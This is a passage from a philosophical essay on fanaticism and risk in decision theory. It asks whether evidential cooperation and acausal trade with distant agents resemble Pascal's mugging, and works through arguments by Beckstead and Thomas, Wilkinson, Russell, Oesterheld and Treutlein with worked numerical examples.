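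The same reasoning works with other numbers. A captain with a one in 20,000 chance of reaching the large island should try for it if more than 20,000 people live there. Even people who ignore tiny chances in their own lives can accept this, because each islander is only comparing a larger chance of survival with a smaller one. But the captain's doubt is about the weather, while doubt about acausal gains is partly about whether evidence that someone will benefit is a reason to act at all. The volcano case doesn't settle that.

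### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas generalize the devil's offers to show that every theory of the value of risky prospects must be reckless, timid or intransitive. "Reckless" means nearly the same as "fanatical" here. If a theory isn't timid, some increase in the prize can always make up for a slight cut in its probability, and enough slight cuts will bring the probability as low as you like. If the theory is also transitive, the resulting long shot is better than the sure thing you started with, so the theory is reckless. Their proof works for any good that can come in ever larger amounts, and for any standard of what counts as a slight cut.

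An intransitive theory lets you approve of every trade and still prefer God's ticket to the devil's last one. But if you would pay a small fee to swap back to God's ticket, the devil can collect the fee and offer the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour intransitivity, though they think it reasonable to become more confident in it after seeing what the alternatives involve.

Timidity requires more than refusing one of the devil's bargains. Consider a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might rank it no lower than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Now change the raffle so that a win saves 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people the other 1%. This looks like an obvious improvement, and so does a second change, to 100,000 or 998 people at the same odds. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and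 otherwise saves nobody. If the timid theory is transitive, it therefore implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement, even though each change saves ten times as many people in one case and loses only one more person in a case 99 times less likely.

Wilkinson adds a dilemma about scale. Suppose that no prize at odds of one in 20,000 is better than saving 100 people for certain. If a large enough prize at those odds could still be better than saving one person for certain, then multiplying both the prize and the number of people saved by 100 would change which option is better, although the two choices have the same structure. People who put a ceiling on utility accept this. If no prize at those odds could be better than even a trivial sure good, then somewhere between one in 20,000 and certainty there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that curing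 one headache at the higher probability is no worse than saving any number of lives at the lower one. People who ignore chances below a threshold face this problem instead.

Even someone who thinks timidity is probably right may have to act recklessly. Suppose she is unsure which theory of value is true, ranks her options by expected utility, and always prefers one option to another when every theory she takes seriously ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas show that her utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If one of those functions has no upper limit, the sum has none either, however small that function's weight. They treat this as a problem for this way of handling moral uncertainty, rather than as a proof that everyone should be reckless.

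### Distant facts that should not matter

Wilkinson's strongest argument is that people who reject fanaticism must let irrelevant facts about distant times and places affect their choices. A ceiling on utility has this effect directly, as in Kosonen's case about humanity's past, but Wilkinson argues that the problem also arises without one.

Suppose you care about the total amount of good in the universe, including the past, which you can't change. You can save one life for certain or take a one-in-20,000 chance of saving a vast number, and you judge the gamble no better. You are also unsure how much good there was in the Indus Valley civilization of the Bronze Age.

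For any target total, saving one life will get the universe there only if it would otherwise fall short by one life or less. A successful gamble can make up a much larger shortfall. The gamble gives you the better chance of reaching the target if your uncertainty about the Indus Valley is so wide that any shortfall has less than a one in 20,000 chance of being one life or less. With a suitable spread of uncertainty and a large enough prize, this is true for every target. Wilkinson uses a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails thin out very slowly. In this example, it is wide enough if your best guess about the Indus Valley has an even chance of being wrong by at least 20,000 lives.

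Few decision theorists reject stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. By this principle, the gamble is now better than saving the one life. Yet if you spent years on archaeology and learned exactly how much good the Indus Valley contained, you would add the same amount to both options and again judge the gamble no better. You know today that you would reach this verdict whatever you dug up. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism. You could avoid it by letting a known amount of past good change the ranking, but then your choice would depend on what happened thousands of years ago.

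Tarsney argues that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to have this effect in practice, at least for chances down to one in a billion. Wilkinson's argument usually doesn't apply to acausal cooperation, though, even if there are many inhabited planets, as its supporters expect. The argument requires the gamble to be independent of the background, and an acausal gamble can succeed only if the universe is large enough to contain suitable partners. A universe that large probably contains a great deal of good anyway, so the gamble may do little to raise the chance of reaching a modest target, and saving one life for certain might do more.

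Beckstead and Thomas give a related argument that doesn't depend on such a wide spread of uncertainty. Suppose you can create a trillion lives if an unlikely event happens, or one life if another event, more than a trillion times less likely, happens. The first option is obviously better. Now suppose that the likelier event would also bring one life into existence in a distant galaxy, whatever you do. If you count everyone, you are choosing between a small chance of a trillion and one lives and a very slightly higher chance of one life. In some cases like this, a timid theory fails to rank the first option higher only because of a life you can't affect.

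### The St. Petersburg game

Fanatics have their own trouble with the St. Petersburg game when it pays in units of value instead of dollars. If value has no ceiling, an expected value maximizer thinks the game is better than any prize it can pay. Whatever she wins, she would rather swap it for another game, even though the second game is no better than the first before she plays.

Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem doesn't depend on expected value theory. If fanaticism is true, then for any prize there is a second prize such that a one-half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain, a third such that a one-quarter chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A lottery offering the second prize with probability one half, the third with probability one quarter, and so on, is better than every prize it can give. The fanatic must therefore reject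 the very plausible principle that one option is better than another if it is better than every possible outcome of the other. The only way to avoid this is to deny that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well in every case, which seems even harder to deny.

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses St. Petersburg games against both arguments from distant facts. Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument assumes that if option A would be no better than option B whatever you learned, then A is no better than B now. Suppose you can play either of two St. Petersburg games, one with slightly better prizes. Whatever prize you learned the better game would pay, that prize would be no better than playing the other game. But before you learn the prize, the game with better prizes is better. A fanatic therefore has to reject the argument's central assumption,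 so she can't consistently use the argument.

The argument about the distant galaxy has a similar weakness. Beckstead and Thomas's reasoning is easiest to justify if we can always ignore what happens in a galaxy we can't affect when comparing options, even when what happens there is uncertain. Suppose a St. Petersburg game, W, has a one-half chance of creating two lives, a one-quarter chance of creating four, a one-eighth chance of creating eight, and so on. An extra coin flip determines the results of two more games, X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice what W does. If it lands tails, they swap. X and Y each have a one-half chance of creating one life, a one-quarter chance of creating three, a one-eighth chance of creating seven, and so on. Each therefore has the same chances as W, but with one life fewer in every prize, so W is better than either.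 If we can ignore distant galaxies, W here and W again in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W, so both options always create the same total.

Both arguments for fanaticism can survive in a restricted form. For example, distant galaxies might be ignored only when every option has finitely many possible outcomes. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason for this restriction. If a galaxy you can't affect is irrelevant in those cases, it's hard to see why it should matter when some option has infinitely many possible outcomes. Someone who rejects fanaticism can keep the general principles, but only by giving up other attractive assumptions, such as that enough good in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another. Russell doesn't know whether fanaticism is true and thinks every consistent view is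 very strange.

### When expected utility is undefined

The St. Petersburg game is an invented lottery, and you could refuse to believe that anyone will ever offer it. The mathematician Peter de Blanc showed that an ordinary choice can lead to a similar problem if you take enough hypotheses seriously. de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent who puts a number into an unknown environment and gets another number back. The theorem has three main conditions:

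- The agent has tried only finitely many inputs, and her hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input.
- Each of these hypotheses has a positive probability, and a computable rule gives a positive lower limit for it.
- Her utility depends on the environment's output, and its size, ignoring plus and minus signs, is never below some computable function that grows without limit.

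Under these conditions, the expected utility of every untried input is undefined. The sum that should give it never settles on a value.

The proof uses programs that produce enormous numbers. Suppose we list all programs in order and record the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the chosen input. As j increases, this maximum exceeds every computable function infinitely often. The computable limits on the probabilities can't shrink fast enough to offset this growth, so utility multiplied by probability is at least 1 in absolute value for infinitely many hypotheses, and the sum can't converge. Yudkowsky's mugger relied on a similar mismatch between short programs and gigantic numbers, but here the problem comes from the agent's own hypotheses. Since bounded utility always gives a finite sum, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has well-defined expected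 utilities here if and only if it is bounded.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent who acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything she perceives. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of any policy is either undefined or infinite, and if it has no lower limit either, it is undefined. In neither case can she use expected utility to choose between policies. She could bound her utility, use an uncomputable utility function, consider fewer hypotheses, or care about something other than her own perceptions.

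Supporters of acausal cooperation might take the last of these ways out. The theorem doesn't cover the utility function of a person who cares about strangers on a planet she will never observe. But de Blanc thinks a similar argument may work for other utility functions, so her expected utilities might still be undefined. The theorem also doesn't refute fanaticism, which compares a sure good with a gamble that has two outcomes. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to add up every remote possibility and act on the total, whatever it is.

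One response is to stop calculating at that point. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post replying to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that decision theory breaks when values are huge and that people can rationally set it aside, as they did for most of history. Setting it aside would let you keep your wallet, but it would also remove much of the reason to work for an acausal gain with a tiny probability, since the case for that work rests largely on multiplying the probability by an enormous value.

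### Rival long shots

Accepting fanaticism does not by itself favour acausal trade. A day spent working for distant agents can't go to another long shot, so the expected acausal gain, εG, has to exceed the value of the best alternative use of the day, not just C as in the simple rule. Giving Bostrom's mugger the wallet is one such alternative, since Pascal's wallet is also worth one happy day.

| What you get for one day | Chance | Gain in happy days | Expected gain |
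|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal cooperation | 1 in 20,000 | 2 million | 100 days |
| The mugger's promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1,000 quadrillion | 100 days |
| The promise with one more zero | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 10,000 quadrillion | 1,000 days |

The first two offers have the same expected value, but the mugger can persuade Pascal by promising ten times as much, because the probability Pascal assigns to the promise doesn't fall as it grows. Someone who rejects the larger promise because it deserves less belief must also ask whether very large acausal gains deserve less belief.

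A day spent pursuing an acausal gain could go to more respectable projects instead. The donor in Wilkinson's example could fund research into positronium. Russell cites Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of human extinction by one part in a million million million million would do more good than saving 100,000 lives directly. An acausal gain might still be worth pursuing if it took almost no effort, because you could then pursue the other project as well. The more effort it takes, the greater its expected value must be to justify giving up work on these other projects.

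Acausal trade is harder to justify if any of the alternatives offers an infinite payoff. Suppose you are reckless and think an infinite number of happy lives is better than any finite number. For any sure finite good, you would prefer some finite prize at one-in-a-trillion odds. An infinite prize at the same odds is at least as good as that finite prize, so you would prefer it to the sure good too. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that reckless people will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good for certain. They would then prefer Pascal's original wager, or research into living forever, to a finite acausal gain, as long as these offered a better chance of an infinite payoff.

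A supporter of ECL could reply that an infinite universe contains infinitely many partners, so her gain is infinite too. Even if that is right, and helping infinitely many partners improves a total that may already be infinite, she still has to show that cooperation offers the best chance of an infinite gain. Under a slightly stronger assumption, Beckstead and Thomas find that a reckless person will accept any finite loss to raise that chance from one in 20,000 to one in 19,999. If religious devotion or medical research raised the chance more than acausal cooperation did, she would have to spend her day on that instead.

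Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people with finite and infinite aims might often agree in practice. Helping humanity survive and flourish could be the best way to secure a large finite good, and it would also give our descendants more time to look for an infinite one. But they also imagine those descendants becoming almost certain that no infinite payoff is possible, yet still spending nearly everything on looking for one instead of building the utopia within their reach.

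Estimates of tiny probabilities are also too rough to rank the rivals confidently. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who tells you that a small donation has a one-in-80-quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the true chance could be anywhere from one to nine in 400 quadrillion, the expected number of lives saved is anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25. Even a fanatic couldn't be sure the donation is better than saving one life for certain. No expert has measured the chance of an acausal gain. In the example above, an error by a factor of ten in either direction would put the expected value anywhere from 10 to 1,000 days.

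## The reply that many partners make some gain likely

Supporters of ECL can answer the charge of Pascal's mugging without accepting fanaticism, because they deny that the chance of a gain is tiny. Your influence on any one distant agent may be slight, but a large universe contains so many agents that you very probably influence some of them. Oesterheld argues that in Pascal's mugging a huge reward outweighs its low probability, whereas in ECL a huge number of nearly independent small chances makes a good result probable. The difference is easy to miss because both calculations multiply a very small number by a very large one. Pascal's mugging is like holding one lottery ticket with an enormous prize, while ECL is like holding tickets in a billion separate lotteries with modest prizes.

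### What a small influence could be

A small influence could mean a slight but certain effect on every agent. Suppose a billion equally rich agents must each decide how to divide their resources, and your generosity is a sure sign that each gives away an extra millionth of hers. Together, the extra gifts equal everything that 1,000 of the agents own. The comparison with the mugger fails because the agents' response is certain.

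If agents can only cooperate or defect, your choice is certain to have a small effect on the probability that correlated agents cooperate. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with you, since many have probably never heard of this kind of cooperation, and that your cooperating raises the probability that each of the rest cooperates by 1 percentage point. If there are a billion correlated agents, you can expect 10 million more of them to cooperate. The uncorrelated agents may benefit from your cooperation without returning it, but that is no reason to defect, because your choice doesn't affect what they do.

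A shift in probability doesn't guarantee that more agents cooperate. Suppose each of a billion agents cooperates with probability 0.5 if you defect and 0.500001 if you cooperate. Your cooperation raises the expected number of cooperators by 1,000, but if the agents choose independently, chance typically moves the total up or down by about 16,000. With a million times as many agents, your cooperation adds an expected billion cooperators, while chance typically moves the total by only about 16 million. Your effect grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

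A small influence could also be a small chance of a full effect. Your choice probably has no bearing on a given agent's, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that she will do whatever you do. This looks more like the mugger's offer, and Oesterheld compares it to drawing balls from a box of a million. Each draw has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of producing a blue ball. You would bet against blue on any particular draw, but you can be nearly certain that the box contains quite a few blue balls.

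### A billion agents and one chance in a million

Suppose there are a billion agents and each has a one-in-a-million chance of following your choice. The expected number of followers is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 1,000. If the uncertainty is separate for each agent, the actual number will almost certainly be close to that. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far it typically strays from the expected value, is about 32, so there is a 99.8% chance of having between 900 and 1,100 followers. The chance of having none is about one in 10⁴³⁴.

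Now suppose that a single fact determines whether all billion agents follow you or none do. The expected number of followers is still 1,000, because you have a one-in-a-million chance of a billion followers. But the chance that you influence nobody is now 99.9999%. If each follower is worth the same to you, the expected gain from cooperating is the same in both cases. Someone who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 would count the gain in the first case and ignore it in the second.

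You can change Oesterheld's example in the same way by choosing a box at random from 1,000, where one is filled with blue balls and the rest contain none. Your first draw still has a one-in-1,000 chance of being blue, but your box almost certainly contains no blue balls. If you do draw a blue ball, you learn that every other ball in the box is blue, whereas in Oesterheld's box you would learn nothing about the next draw.

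Uncertainty about acausal influence is at least partly like uncertainty about which box you have. If you learned that an agent in another galaxy with very different values follows your choices, you would think it more likely that others do too. Oesterheld makes a similar inference in arguing that anti-correlated agents are rare, namely that hearing that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should slightly raise your estimate of how many do.

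His reply to the mugging charge requires only that the agents' decisions be mostly independent of one another, which they can be even if each is weakly correlated with yours. If each agent's decision has a correlation of 0.001 with yours, and the agents have no other connection, the correlation between any two of their decisions is only 0.000001. But whatever makes distant agents think like you probably also makes them think like one another.

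The agents might fall into groups that each share a style of decision-making. Suppose the billion agents form 1,000 groups of a million, and each group has a one-in-a-million chance of following you, with its members all following or none. The expected number of followers is 1,000 again, but the chance of having any is only one in 1,000. With a million groups of 1,000 agents, that chance would be about 63%. The reply therefore depends on the number of separate chances, which may be much smaller than the number of agents.

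### Combining the doubts

A realistic estimate includes both shared and separate uncertainty. Let q be the shared probability that acausal influence of the relevant kind is real at all. If it is real, let p be the separate chance that each of N partners follows you. The chance that at least one follows is then

q × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

As N grows, the part in brackets approaches 1, so the whole chance approaches q but never exceeds it.

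The table shows four ways of reaching the same one-in-a-million chance for each of a billion partners. The expected number of followers is 1,000 in every row.

| Chance that influence is real (q) | Chance per partner if it is real (p) | Chance that anyone follows | Followers if influence is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | 1 in 1,000,000 | almost 100% | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | about 10,000 |
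| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | about 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | certain | 0.0001% | 1 billion |

To judge whether ECL resembles Pascal's mugging, you therefore need to know how much of your doubt is shared, as well as how faint your link to each agent is. If q is one in 10, cooperating is an ordinary gamble, and no seriously proposed threshold for ignoring small chances would rule it out. If q is one in a million, Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds would both rule it out.

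Supporters of ECL would accept that it is a Pascal's mugging only if your influence on agents other than exact copies of you is all or nothing, and most likely nothing. But they think few people would believe this unless they were already very confident in CDT, which they consider unjustified. They don't find a large world or acausal influence especially improbable. They accept that this reply doesn't help someone who thinks EDT is almost certainly wrong and cooperates only because the stakes would be so high if it were right.

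Influence might be all or nothing even if EDT is correct, because your choice could be evidence only about agents so similar to you that they also share your values. You would then have no useful influence anywhere, however large the universe. Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection, because an agent can follow EDT whatever she values and however she estimates probabilities. But he admits that it is hard to draw definite conclusions without an agreed formal theory of such decisions.

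Also, no one has a good measure of how similar two decision procedures are. Perhaps two fully specified procedures are either logically equivalent or not linked at all, and no human is equivalent to anyone with different goals. These doubts apply to all partners at once, so they lower q. But you would have to be extraordinarily confident that they are correct to lower q to one in 10 quadrillion, the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

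### When more partners do not help

You can influence 1,000 agents without gaining from all of them, because some of those who follow your choice share your values. When they cooperate, they give up something you care about, just as you do. Treutlein includes this loss in a model of ECL with n agents in separate universes. Each agent has a type, which combines her values and her circumstances, and cares about the total of what everyone produces for her values. Because n is large, she can ignore her own output and consider only what she expects from the rest.

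Suppose there are two types, and x is the probability you assign to another agent being of the other type. A compromise is good for you if

(n − 1) × x × gain > (n − 1) × (1 − x) × loss,

where the gain is what each agent of the other type adds to your goals by cooperating, and the loss is what each agent of your own type gives up. The number of agents appears on both sides and cancels out. Once there are enough agents for your own contribution to be negligible, a billion partners make the compromise no more attractive than a million.

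In Oesterheld's example about suffering and art, you give up one unit of your own goals to provide 100 units for others. If the exchange is equally favourable in the other direction, you benefit as long as 100x is greater than 1 − x, where x is the other type's share of the other agents. That share must therefore be more than 1 in 101. If it is smaller, the exchange isn't worthwhile, however many agents there are.

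Doubts about whether agents are linked to you work the same way. Treutlein divides each type into cooperators, whose decisions are linked, and others, whose decisions are not. If only one in 10,000 agents of either type is a cooperator, the comparison hardly changes, provided n is large enough, because the rest behave the same way whatever you do. But if the types are equally common, and one in 10 agents with your values is linked to you, compared with one in 1,000 agents with other values, each linked agent of the other type must provide more than 100 times what each linked agent of your own type gives up for you to gain. If DiGiovanni is right that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, a larger universe doesn't solve this problem.

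Treutlein also works out how much both types gain if they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains. The table gives the gain as a percentage of what each type could achieve for itself without cooperating. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount of value.

| Probability that another agent is of the other type | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
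|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.005% | 0.7% |

If agents have logarithmic returns and only 100 units of resources, they stop trading once the probability falls to one in 100. Agents with plenty of resources can therefore tolerate much more doubt about their partners than agents with few.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that all the agents start from the same prior probabilities and that there are far fewer types than agents. Treutlein warns that if there are about as many types as agents, the situation may be more like one with only a few players. A billion agents who all have different values might be worth no more to you than a handful of partners.

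Treutlein's model also shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. It uses dependency equilibria, in which each agent's choice is best for her given the evidence it provides about the others. If an outcome is at least as good for every agent as the one where they all pursue their own goals, it can be an equilibrium of this kind. But the outcome where they all pursue their own goals is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the agents' decisions are independent. So you can know that evidential reasoners could cooperate and still not know what your own cooperation is evidence of.

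Even agents who want to cooperate may not know how. Oesterheld describes a case in which you and two other people think alike and can send one another cake, but can't communicate. You have one vanilla cake and one strawberry, and like vanilla twice as much as strawberry. The second person has three vanilla cakes but likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla. The third has one strawberry cake and likes both flavours equally. All three of you gain if the second person ends up with one strawberry cake, the third with two vanilla cakes, and you with the rest. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone. If you send the second person some strawberry cake, you can't work out how much vanilla to expect from her just by knowing that she thinks like you, because she is in a different position.

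Some supporters of ECL suggest a more general commitment to do your best for the combined values of all the agents you cooperate with. Agents with very different options could face nearly the same choice about whether to make this commitment, so if you make it, that could be evidence that they do too. The agents would still have to agree on how much weight to give each one's values, and some might prefer to cooperate in a smaller group. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 units each without cooperating. The Nash bargaining solution gives two of them 4.33 units each and the third 5.67. But the first two can get 5 units each by cooperating only with each other, so they have a reason to leave the third out.

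### Trade by mutual prediction

In ECL, one generous policy can be evidence about many agents at once. Acausal trade is more demanding because the two agents must predict each other. *Acausal trade* notes that they may have to do this without any direct evidence that the other exists. A suitable partner must exist, you must pick her out from all the agents who might exist, you must predict her, and she must predict you. If each of these four conditions has a one-in-30 chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are met, the chance of a deal with a particular candidate is one in 810,000. With a billion candidates, you could still expect about 1,200 deals, and if the candidates' chances were independent, you would almost certainly get at least one.

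But you would have to work out what each candidate wants, and there are far more possible agents than anyone could study one by one. The candidates will also offer less if they doubt that you exist. Treutlein credits Armstrong with discovering this effect, which Armstrong called a "double decrease". Suppose you and another agent can each help the other, and a unit of help is worth one unit of effort to whoever receives it. Each additional bit of help takes more effort than the last, so that once you have provided x units, further help takes x units of effort per unit. If both of you certainly exist, you each provide one unit, because beyond that point help takes more effort than it is worth. Each of you spends half a unit of effort, receives one unit of help, and gains half a unit. If each of you thinks the other exists with probability q, you both stop at q units. You spend q²/2 and expect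 to receive q², so your expected gain is q²/2. When q is one in 10, this is a hundredth of the gain when both are certain.

Having many possible partners makes some gain likely without making it large. If a billion candidates each have a one-in-a-million chance of existing, the expected number of partners is 1,000. But if helping one partner does nothing for the others, your expected gain is only 0.0005 units, compared with 500 units from 1,000 partners who certainly exist. About 1,000 of the candidates will almost certainly exist, but they will each give you only a millionth of a unit, because they are just as unsure that you exist. Uncertainty reduces the gain less if the candidates want some of the same things, because one act can then help many of them.

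Other practical problems could reduce the number of partners further. Their goals may be incompatible with yours, or they may have a different idea of a fair exchange. Designers may have built some agents not to trade. You may also be an unusual kind of agent. A partner who can't observe you has only a general idea of which kinds of agents are likely to exist, and you can't tell her that your kind does. She will offer little to agents like you, which gives you less reason to offer her anything. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no trade at all.

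A more basic problem is that each partner must predict the other. If Ben would carve statues whatever Ana did, she would get them without planting her garden. She has a reason to plant it only if Ben's prediction depends on what she actually chooses, so he needs to understand in detail how she thinks. Logical proofs about each other's behaviour could let them avoid endlessly simulating each other, but neither has the other's source code to reason from. But if a distant superintelligence already knows what you have done, nothing it does can be further evidence about your choice, so it has no reason to cooperate for the sake of influencing you.

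Much of this uncertainty is shared across potential partners. If an agent who has never observed you can't predict you well enough to trade, adding more agents of the same kind doesn't help. Agents might do better to give up one-to-one deals and produce whatever a broad community of traders would value. They would then no longer need to identify a particular partner, and their cooperation would look more like ECL.

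Treutlein thinks that humans might be able to take part in ECL, but that acausal trade is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he sees no difference in principle between the two, because a similar circularity affects ECL. You can't settle your beliefs about a similar agent before you choose, because those beliefs depend partly on your choice. In a comment on an earlier draft, which Treutlein quotes, Max Daniel connects this problem to his doubts about whether ECL has practical implications for humans. If the problem has no solution that humans can use, it affects all our potential partners at once.

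## Whether evidential reasoning removes the risk

Supporters of ECL use the number of distant agents to argue that an acausal gain is likely. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson (2022) also uses their number to argue that anyone who accepts EDT and cares equally about everyone's welfare must in practice treat every moral gamble as an expected value maximizer would. On this view, such a person can't reject a gamble with other people's lives just because it will probably fail.

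In Wilkinson's example, you can save one drowning person for certain or spin a roulette wheel. The wheel has a 1/37 chance of saving 38 people and otherwise saves nobody. It saves 38/37 people in expectation, or about 1.03, which is slightly more than the certain option. Many people would still rather save the one person for certain.

### Caution about lives and caution about chances

You are risk-averse about lives if you would rather save a certain number than take a gamble that saves the same number on average. Expected utility theory explains this with a concave utility function, under which each extra life adds less utility than the one before. If saving v lives has a utility of √v, saving one person has a utility of 1 and spinning the wheel has an expected utility of √38/37, or about 0.17. You can use this function and still think that every life matters equally, because utility here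 also reflects your attitude to risk. The function √v has no upper limit, unlike a bounded utility function.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that concave utility fails to distinguish two kinds of people. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but doesn't want to risk going home with nothing. Both prefer a sure $50 to a coin flip for $100, and under expected utility theory both must have concave utility functions. Such functions can also have absurd consequences. Buchak cites a result by Matthew Rabin about someone who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, no matter how rich she was. If concave utility explains her refusal, she must also refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount at all.

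Buchak accounts for Bob's caution with a risk function, r, which turns probabilities into weights. If a gamble has two possible outcomes and p is the chance of the better one, its risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

When r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse person has a convex risk function, such as r(p) = p², so a given increase in the chance of a good outcome matters more when that outcome is already more likely. With this function, Bob values the coin flip for $100 at 0.25 × $100, or $25. For a gamble with more outcomes, you start with the worst payoff and add each increase to the next payoff, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that next payoff. If a gamble pays $1 with probability one half, $2 with probability one quarter and $4 with probability one quarter, Bob values it at 1 + r(½) × 1 + r(¼) ×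 2, or about $1.38, compared with its expected value of $2. If he counts every life equally, he values the roulette wheel at 38 × (1/37)², or about 0.03 lives.

A critic can also use either kind of risk aversion to turn down an acausal gain. With square-root utility, the one-in-20,000 chance of two million happy days is worth 0.07 units, compared with 1 for a sure day. With r(p) = p², it is worth 0.005. But both figures would exceed 1 if the gain were more than 400 million days, so both kinds of risk aversion make long shots less attractive without avoiding fanaticism.

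### The same choice, many times over

Risk matters less if you can take a favourable gamble repeatedly. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that someone who follows Buchak's theory and judges her choices as parts of one long course of action will choose almost as she would under expected utility theory. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that a lifetime may not be long enough for this to happen. Some important choices, such as Truman's decision about the atomic bomb, come up only once. Even then, the other gambles in a person's life can bring her closer to risk neutrality, but they may not be enough if the one-off choice has far higher stakes.

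Under EDT, a large universe can play the role of a long life. If your choice is evidence about what many similar agents will do in similar situations, even a choice you make once is like one you make many times. Suppose n agents, including you, will all choose the same way. Under EDT, you would then compare saving n people for certain with the results of n separate spins. This reasoning requires you to care about strangers in distant galaxies and to judge an outcome by adding up all the good in it. It doesn't apply to a gamble that affects only your own happiness.

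One objection, which Eells and Ahmed raised in reply to the smoking lesion case, is that your urge to spin the wheel is already evidence of what similar agents will do, so your choice adds none. Wilkinson answers that similar agents also resemble you in how they respond to their urges, and you learn how you respond only by choosing. Anti-correlated agents, who tend to do the opposite of what you do, would cancel out some of the similar ones. But you have probably met many people who think somewhat as you do, so anti-correlated agents would be in the majority only if your position were unusual.

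Wilkinson says that with 1,000 repetitions, both √v and r(p) = p² favour the wheel. The table shows whether this holds, using a normal approximation for the REU of repeated spins.

| Repetitions | √v: save one each time | √v: spin each time | r(p) = p²: save one each time | r(p) = p²: spin each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 31.9 | 1,000 | 917 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 320 | 100,000 | 101,600 |

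The claim is correct for square-root utility but not for r(p) = p². Squaring a probability gives the chance that something happens in both of two independent tries, so REU with this function is the average result of the worse of two tries. In a series of n spins, you save about 1.027n people on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.16√n. The worse of two such series falls short of that average by about 0.56 standard deviations on average. The wheel's advantage of 0.027n exceeds this shortfall only when n is more than about 16,500.

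Wilkinson makes the same mistake in the paper on the long run, where the choice is between curing one person of blindness and taking a one-in-100 chance of curing 101 people. Wilkinson says that 11 repetitions are enough for someone with r(p) = p² to prefer the gamble, but the correct figure is about 320,000. With 11 repetitions, that person would value the gamble at about 1.1 cures and the safe option at 11.

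These corrections matter more for arguments about a lifetime than for the argument from EDT. Hardly anyone will face 16,500 choices like the one about the wheel, but a very large universe could easily contain that many similar agents.

A large universe could contain enough agents who choose as you do to make even a very unlikely gamble safe. Suppose you can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving two million, and a trillion agents are certain to choose as you do. In ECL, the doubt was about whether distant agents would follow you, but here it is about whether each gamble succeeds. If you all gamble and the results are independent, about a million gambles will succeed. The expected number saved is 2 per agent, and the standard deviation of that average is only 0.002, compared with 2,000 for a single agent.

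The trillion agents are therefore almost certain to save about twice as many people by gambling as by playing safe. A little over a million agents would be enough for both √v and r(p) = p² to favour the gamble. With a trillion, even someone who ignores small probabilities has to take the gamble seriously, because many successes are no longer improbable.

### From many agents to infinitely many

No finite number of agents would make everyone risk-neutral. With r(p) = p³, the wheel needs about 37,000 repetitions instead of 16,500, and higher powers require more. A person who cares only about the worst possible result will never prefer the wheel, because all the spins might fail.

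With some utility functions, repetition makes no difference. If saving v lives has a utility of 1 − 2⁻ᵛ, you are as willing to gamble after saving 1,000 people as after saving none, so you would turn down a million spins of the wheel just as you would turn down one. Options with equal expected value are another exception. If you have a concave utility function and prefer saving one person to a coin flip that saves two or none, you will keep that preference however often you repeat the choice.

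To deal with these exceptions, Wilkinson appeals to cosmological theories that imply an infinite universe with infinitely many agents like you. But a result that holds as a number grows may not hold when the number is infinite. If you start with a square metre and keep doubling its width and halving its height, the area never changes, but a line of infinite width and no height doesn't have that area. Infinite totals are also hard to compare. If infinitely many agents each save one person, the total saved is infinite, and if they all spin the wheel instead, it is almost certainly infinite too.

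Wilkinson compares such worlds using a principle called Expansionism. Start at any point in space and time, and let V(x) and W(x) be the value at place x in two possible worlds. Within a distance d of the starting point, add up the differences:

Σ [V(x) − W(x)].

The world with values V is better if, for every starting point, this sum stays above zero once the distance d is large enough.

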